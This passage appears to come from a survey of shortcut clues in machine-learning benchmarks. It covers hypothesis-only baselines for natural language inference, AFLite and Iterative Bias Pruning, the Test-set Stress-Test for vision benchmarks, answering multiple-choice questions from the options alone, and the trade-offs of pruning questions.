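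Besides the negations in contradictions, there were clues in the other two classes. Crowd workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and neutral hypotheses by adding a reason. The example in the SNLI instructions contains the words "animals" and "outdoors" and a reason ("to catch a stick"), so it probably encouraged these habits.

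Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). The hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six of them. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses. But on a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another task, the model reached 86.6% accuracy, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences (80.6%).

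Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, a 2024 paper, found that hypothesis-only classifiers do well on these hypotheses. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on another model's than on SNLI, so different models' hypotheses may contain similar clues.

Gururangan and colleagues used their classifier to divide each test set into an Easy subset, which it labelled correctly, and a Hard subset, which it did not. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on Easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on Hard ones. On MultiNLI the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that the models rely heavily on the clues. The comparison doesn't prove this, because a full model may solve many Easy pairs without the clues, as Amirkhani and Pilehvar's later results suggest.

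### Removing predictable examples

AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for building a benchmark of commonsense problems, removes easy examples without anyone having to name the clue. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on a random tenth of the data and set that tenth aside. Use the network to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
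2. Split the remaining examples at random 64 times. Each time, train a linear classifier on 50,000 of them and let it predict the others.
3. Compute each example's predictability, the share of these predictions that are correct.
4. Remove the 10,000 most predictable examples, as long as their predictability is at least 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until fewer than 10,000 examples qualify.

The average predictability is the accuracy that such classifiers reach on the dataset. Ideally the method would find the subset where this accuracy is lowest, but there are too many subsets to try, so it removes examples in batches. Recomputing the scores after each batch makes the filtered dataset harder. When Le Bras and colleagues used one classifier and did all the removal at once, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining examples, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

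"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" first tests AFLite on artificial data. The points lay in concentric circles, which a linear classifier can't separate, but 75% of them also had extra features that revealed the class. On the version with the clearest circles, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%. The accuracy of a more flexible classifier, which could learn the circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

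The next table gives accuracy on SNLI. The first column names the model whose features AFLite used.

| Features used for filtering | Training pairs left | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filtering | 550,000 | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| none (random subset) | 92,000 | 88.3% | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| ESIM with GloVe (an older model) | 138,000 | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
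| BERT | 109,000 | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains only about four of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost. But RoBERTa's score depends on which model did the filtering, and it is lowest when the filter used RoBERTa's own features. Some of the drop therefore comes from choosing test examples that are hard for RoBERTa in particular, so the score is a poor estimate of how well RoBERTa understands sentences.

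Human accuracy fell by 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are genuinely easy. Its simple classifiers use features of both sentences, so they can also predict an example's label for legitimate reasons. One removed pair has a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand as the premise and "A man smiles" as the hypothesis, which is a valid entailment. The filter can also keep doubtful labels, such as "neutral" for the pair "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and "A man giving a speech".

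### The Test-set Stress-Test

The usual audit of an image or video benchmark is a blind test, in which a model answers the questions without the image or video. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that this detects only the questions a model can answer from its existing knowledge. A model might answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from general knowledge about refrigerators, but that knowledge doesn't include patterns specific to the benchmark. In VSI-Bench, which tests understanding of room layouts in videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In the depth questions of CV-Bench, an image benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, while bookcases are closer in none of 42. A model can learn such patterns from training questions made with the same templates.

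Their Test-set Stress-Test measures how much a blind model can learn from the benchmark itself:

1. Remove the images and videos, and divide the questions at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on the questions and correct answers of four parts.
3. Score it on the fifth part. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability it gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is a measure of how close the answer is.
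4. Repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Subtract the score that the same model gets without any fine-tuning.

The subtraction separates learnable patterns from prior knowledge. It works on single questions as well as whole benchmarks, so it can flag the questions that depend most on learnable patterns. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. Brown and colleagues use the test set because most benchmarks of this kind have no training set, and because a separate set might lack the quirks of the questions the designers selected.

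The 2026 revision of the paper gives these scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large differences build their questions from templates. MMStar is a useful control because its designers had already removed the questions that language models answered without the image. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scores about the same on MMStar as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (24.2 and 25.5), so an ordinary blind test would not distinguish them. Fine-tuning adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions.

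MMMU tests knowledge of many academic subjects. Fine-tuning does not improve blind accuracy on it, but GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably mostly because it knows the subjects. Blind accuracy on MMMU also rises with the size of the language model, so an audit with a small or old model can understate how many questions a newer one could answer blind.

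The differences are somewhat uncertain. On CV-Bench, they vary between about 13 and 18 points depending on the run and on how questions are divided. On MMMU, the difference is +5.4 if we count correct answers instead of probabilities. Several VSI-Bench questions can concern the same room, so a model might learn about a room from one question and use that knowledge to answer another. Keeping each room's questions in the same part of the split lowers the result only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

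Brown and colleagues also built a faster version that applies a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to hand-made features of the question text. This makes it possible to see which features matter. For questions about an object's size, nearly all the classifier's success came from the average size of that kind of object in the other questions. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench, for example, average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm.

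### Do the flags identify the right questions?

To test the flags, Brown and colleagues removed questions and measured the gap between a model's scores with and without the video. The gap should widen if the removed questions could be answered without the video. They used LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 other questions made with the VSI-Bench templates. That training had raised its score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the model could have gained most of the improvement without learning anything about videos.

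Their automatic method, Iterative Bias Pruning, removes the highest-scoring questions in batches and recomputes the scores after each batch, as AFLite does. They also made a version of the benchmark by hand, with a separate filter for each type of question. One filter, for example, considers how close an object's size is to the average for its kind.

| How questions were removed | Share removed | Gap |
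|---|---|---|
| none removed | 0% | 12.4 |
| hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |
| automatic, within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| random | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| automatic, multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| random | 19.5% | 12.2 |

Removing questions at random left the gap almost unchanged, an important control because a smaller benchmark gives noisier scores. Automatically removing 54% of the questions widened the gap by about two points more than random removal, and the hand-written filters widened it by more than four. The larger increase came from filters written by people who had studied the clues, and the automatic result came from the random forest with its hand-made features. Neither result tests the language model's flags on VSI-Bench.

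The effect also differed between models. The hand-written filters widened the gap by 6.8 points for one of seven models, 4.3 for fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B and 2.2 for a third. For the other four, the gap changed by between −0.5 and +0.9 points. It widened most for the two models with the highest blind scores, as we would expect if the others had not learned the patterns.

Brown and colleagues did use the language model's flags on MMMU, where they expected no effect. Removing the 100 questions with the largest learnable part changed another video and image model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5. Across 1,000 random removals of 100 questions, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8. This control is weak because the same model's gap also hardly changed when the hand-written filters pruned VSI-Bench.

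The two detectors mostly select different questions to remove. The language model selected 200 questions and the random forest selected 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Using a different language model also changed the ranking considerably. The Stress-Test therefore gives better evidence about a benchmark as a whole than about individual questions.

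### Answering from the choices alone

For multiple-choice language model benchmarks, the equivalent test shows the model the answer options but not the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model (Qwen3-4B) to pick the correct option this way and tested it on questions it had not trained on. The last column of the table estimates the share of questions whose options contain a usable clue, assuming that the model guesses at random on the others.

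| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options | Random guessing | Share with a usable clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 51% | 10% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 83% | 50% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 87% | 25% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% | 91% |

Several of these are repaired versions of earlier benchmarks. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten using wrong answers written by a language model, which made guessing harder but left more clues. In the original TruthfulQA, a model could often find the correct answer by choosing the odd one out. The revised version has only one wrong option to prevent this, but the small model still got 83%. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce its problems. Models do worse on it than on HellaSwag when they are only prompted with the options,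 but better after fine-tuning.

Similarly, MMMU-Pro's designers began by removing the MMMU questions that language models answered without the image, but the small model still reached 51% without seeing the image or the question. Chandak and colleagues pooled two versions of the benchmark, so the model may have remembered some options that appear in both.

### Is a question bad if a blind model can answer it?

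A blind model may use the skill that the benchmark tests. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It could also notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer that question.

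Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, looked for these strategies in the written reasoning of language models. They tested 12 models on three benchmarks, and all 12 scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the questions in ARC, a school science benchmark. One researcher then sorted 180 pieces of reasoning from ARC by strategy. Some used superficial clues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the missing question. When the models tried to guess the question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered wrongly.

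Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, although these texts passed three standard checks. The models may also have seen the questions during training. Still, the result is hard to explain if the models use only superficial clues to answer correctly from the options.

BenchMarker uses this distinction by flagging a question only if models answer it correctly from the options alone and the question they infer is different from the real one. The best judge model agreed with human judgements on 82% of 271 questions, against 64% for always answering "not flawed". But the annotators judged only whether the two questions matched, so this comparison does not test whether a correct answer came from a clue or from luck. BenchMarker takes a majority vote of three models to reduce variation. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would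 still be right on about 16% of questions, and BenchMarker could flag these.

Even if a biased model finds a clue in a benchmark, ordinary models may not use it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 models on a set of 820 commonsense questions they built, and found that the models did not rely on clues in the options when they also saw the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, a 2025 paper, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models do much better with options than without them if they can reason after reading the options. Both results can hold, because a model can benefit from the options by checking each one against the question.

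A direct test is to change the clue without changing the correct answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for benchmarks where a model has to find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. It moves a clue within the record of the attempt, so a change in the model's answer must come from moving the clue.

A blind rule sometimes succeeds because of a problem with the benchmark's answers. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested rules that use only a step's position, across 14 parts of five benchmarks. On τ-bench, one of the five, replaying the attempts confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures. In the other failures, the label followed a convention, usually marking the step where the agent gave up, so choosing the last step was nearly always right. On the confirmed cases alone, position rules did little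 better than chance.

### Is a question sound if every weak model fails it?

A partial-input model can't find a shortcut that involves the part it doesn't see. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding a code letter to each sentence of an SNLI pair. A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction and A with D means neutral, and the other pairs of letters also determine the label. Each letter appears equally often with every label, so neither letter is informative by itself. A model that sees both letters can get every answer right without reading the sentences.

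They then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI data. BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. For "The young boy is crying", the added noun was "camera", and the model correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction. In the training data, children near cameras are usually smiling. Not every such case is a shortcut, though, since a toy train in the premise is some real evidence that a boy "is playing with toys".

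Filtering against weak models has the same limitation. SWAG, a benchmark about how a situation continues, used wrong answers chosen to fool a group of simple classifiers. BERT, which was stronger and had access to the whole input, then solved it easily. Weak models can also all fail on a question because its label is wrong or its wording is unclear. BenchMarker found that models score lower on questions with several writing errors, so a filter that keeps only hard questions may keep badly written ones.

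### What pruning does to coverage

The hand-written filters for VSI-Bench removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The easy ones grew from 4% to 9% of the benchmark, and only 54 medium ones remained. A score of 50% on 54 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points. Brown and colleagues therefore released the pruned version as a separate benchmark, not a replacement.

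The removed questions also tested vision to some extent. From the scores before and after pruning, we can calculate that LLaVA-Video-7B scored about 64 on the removed questions with the video and 56 without it. The video added nearly nine points on these questions, compared with 16.7 on the questions that remained.

Pruning can also reverse a clue, as happened with word overlap when He and colleagues discarded the easy training pairs. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. They also note that Easy pairs contain inferences a model should know, such as that a dog is an animal. In VSI-Bench, removing objects of typical size leaves the unusual ones, so a model could learn to avoid typical answers. Brown and colleagues advise rerunning the Stress-Test on a pruned benchmark before any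 release, but they did not rerun it on theirs.

Designers can change the questions instead. Brown and colleagues suggest collecting more varied answers or rewriting flagged questions, and Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across labels. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger describe a multiple-choice question where three options were kitchen items and the correct one was a car engine. Replacing the engine with a gas stove stopped a model from finding the answer without seeing the question.

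Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options and having the model write its own answer, which a second model checks against the reference answer. On mathematics problems with automatically checkable answers, agreement with the true grades was 0.97 for this method and 0.26 for multiple choice, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The method works only when a question is specific enough to have one answer, and it doesn't remove clues in the question itself, so a model could still answer "2" to every counting question in VSI-Bench and be right more than half the time.
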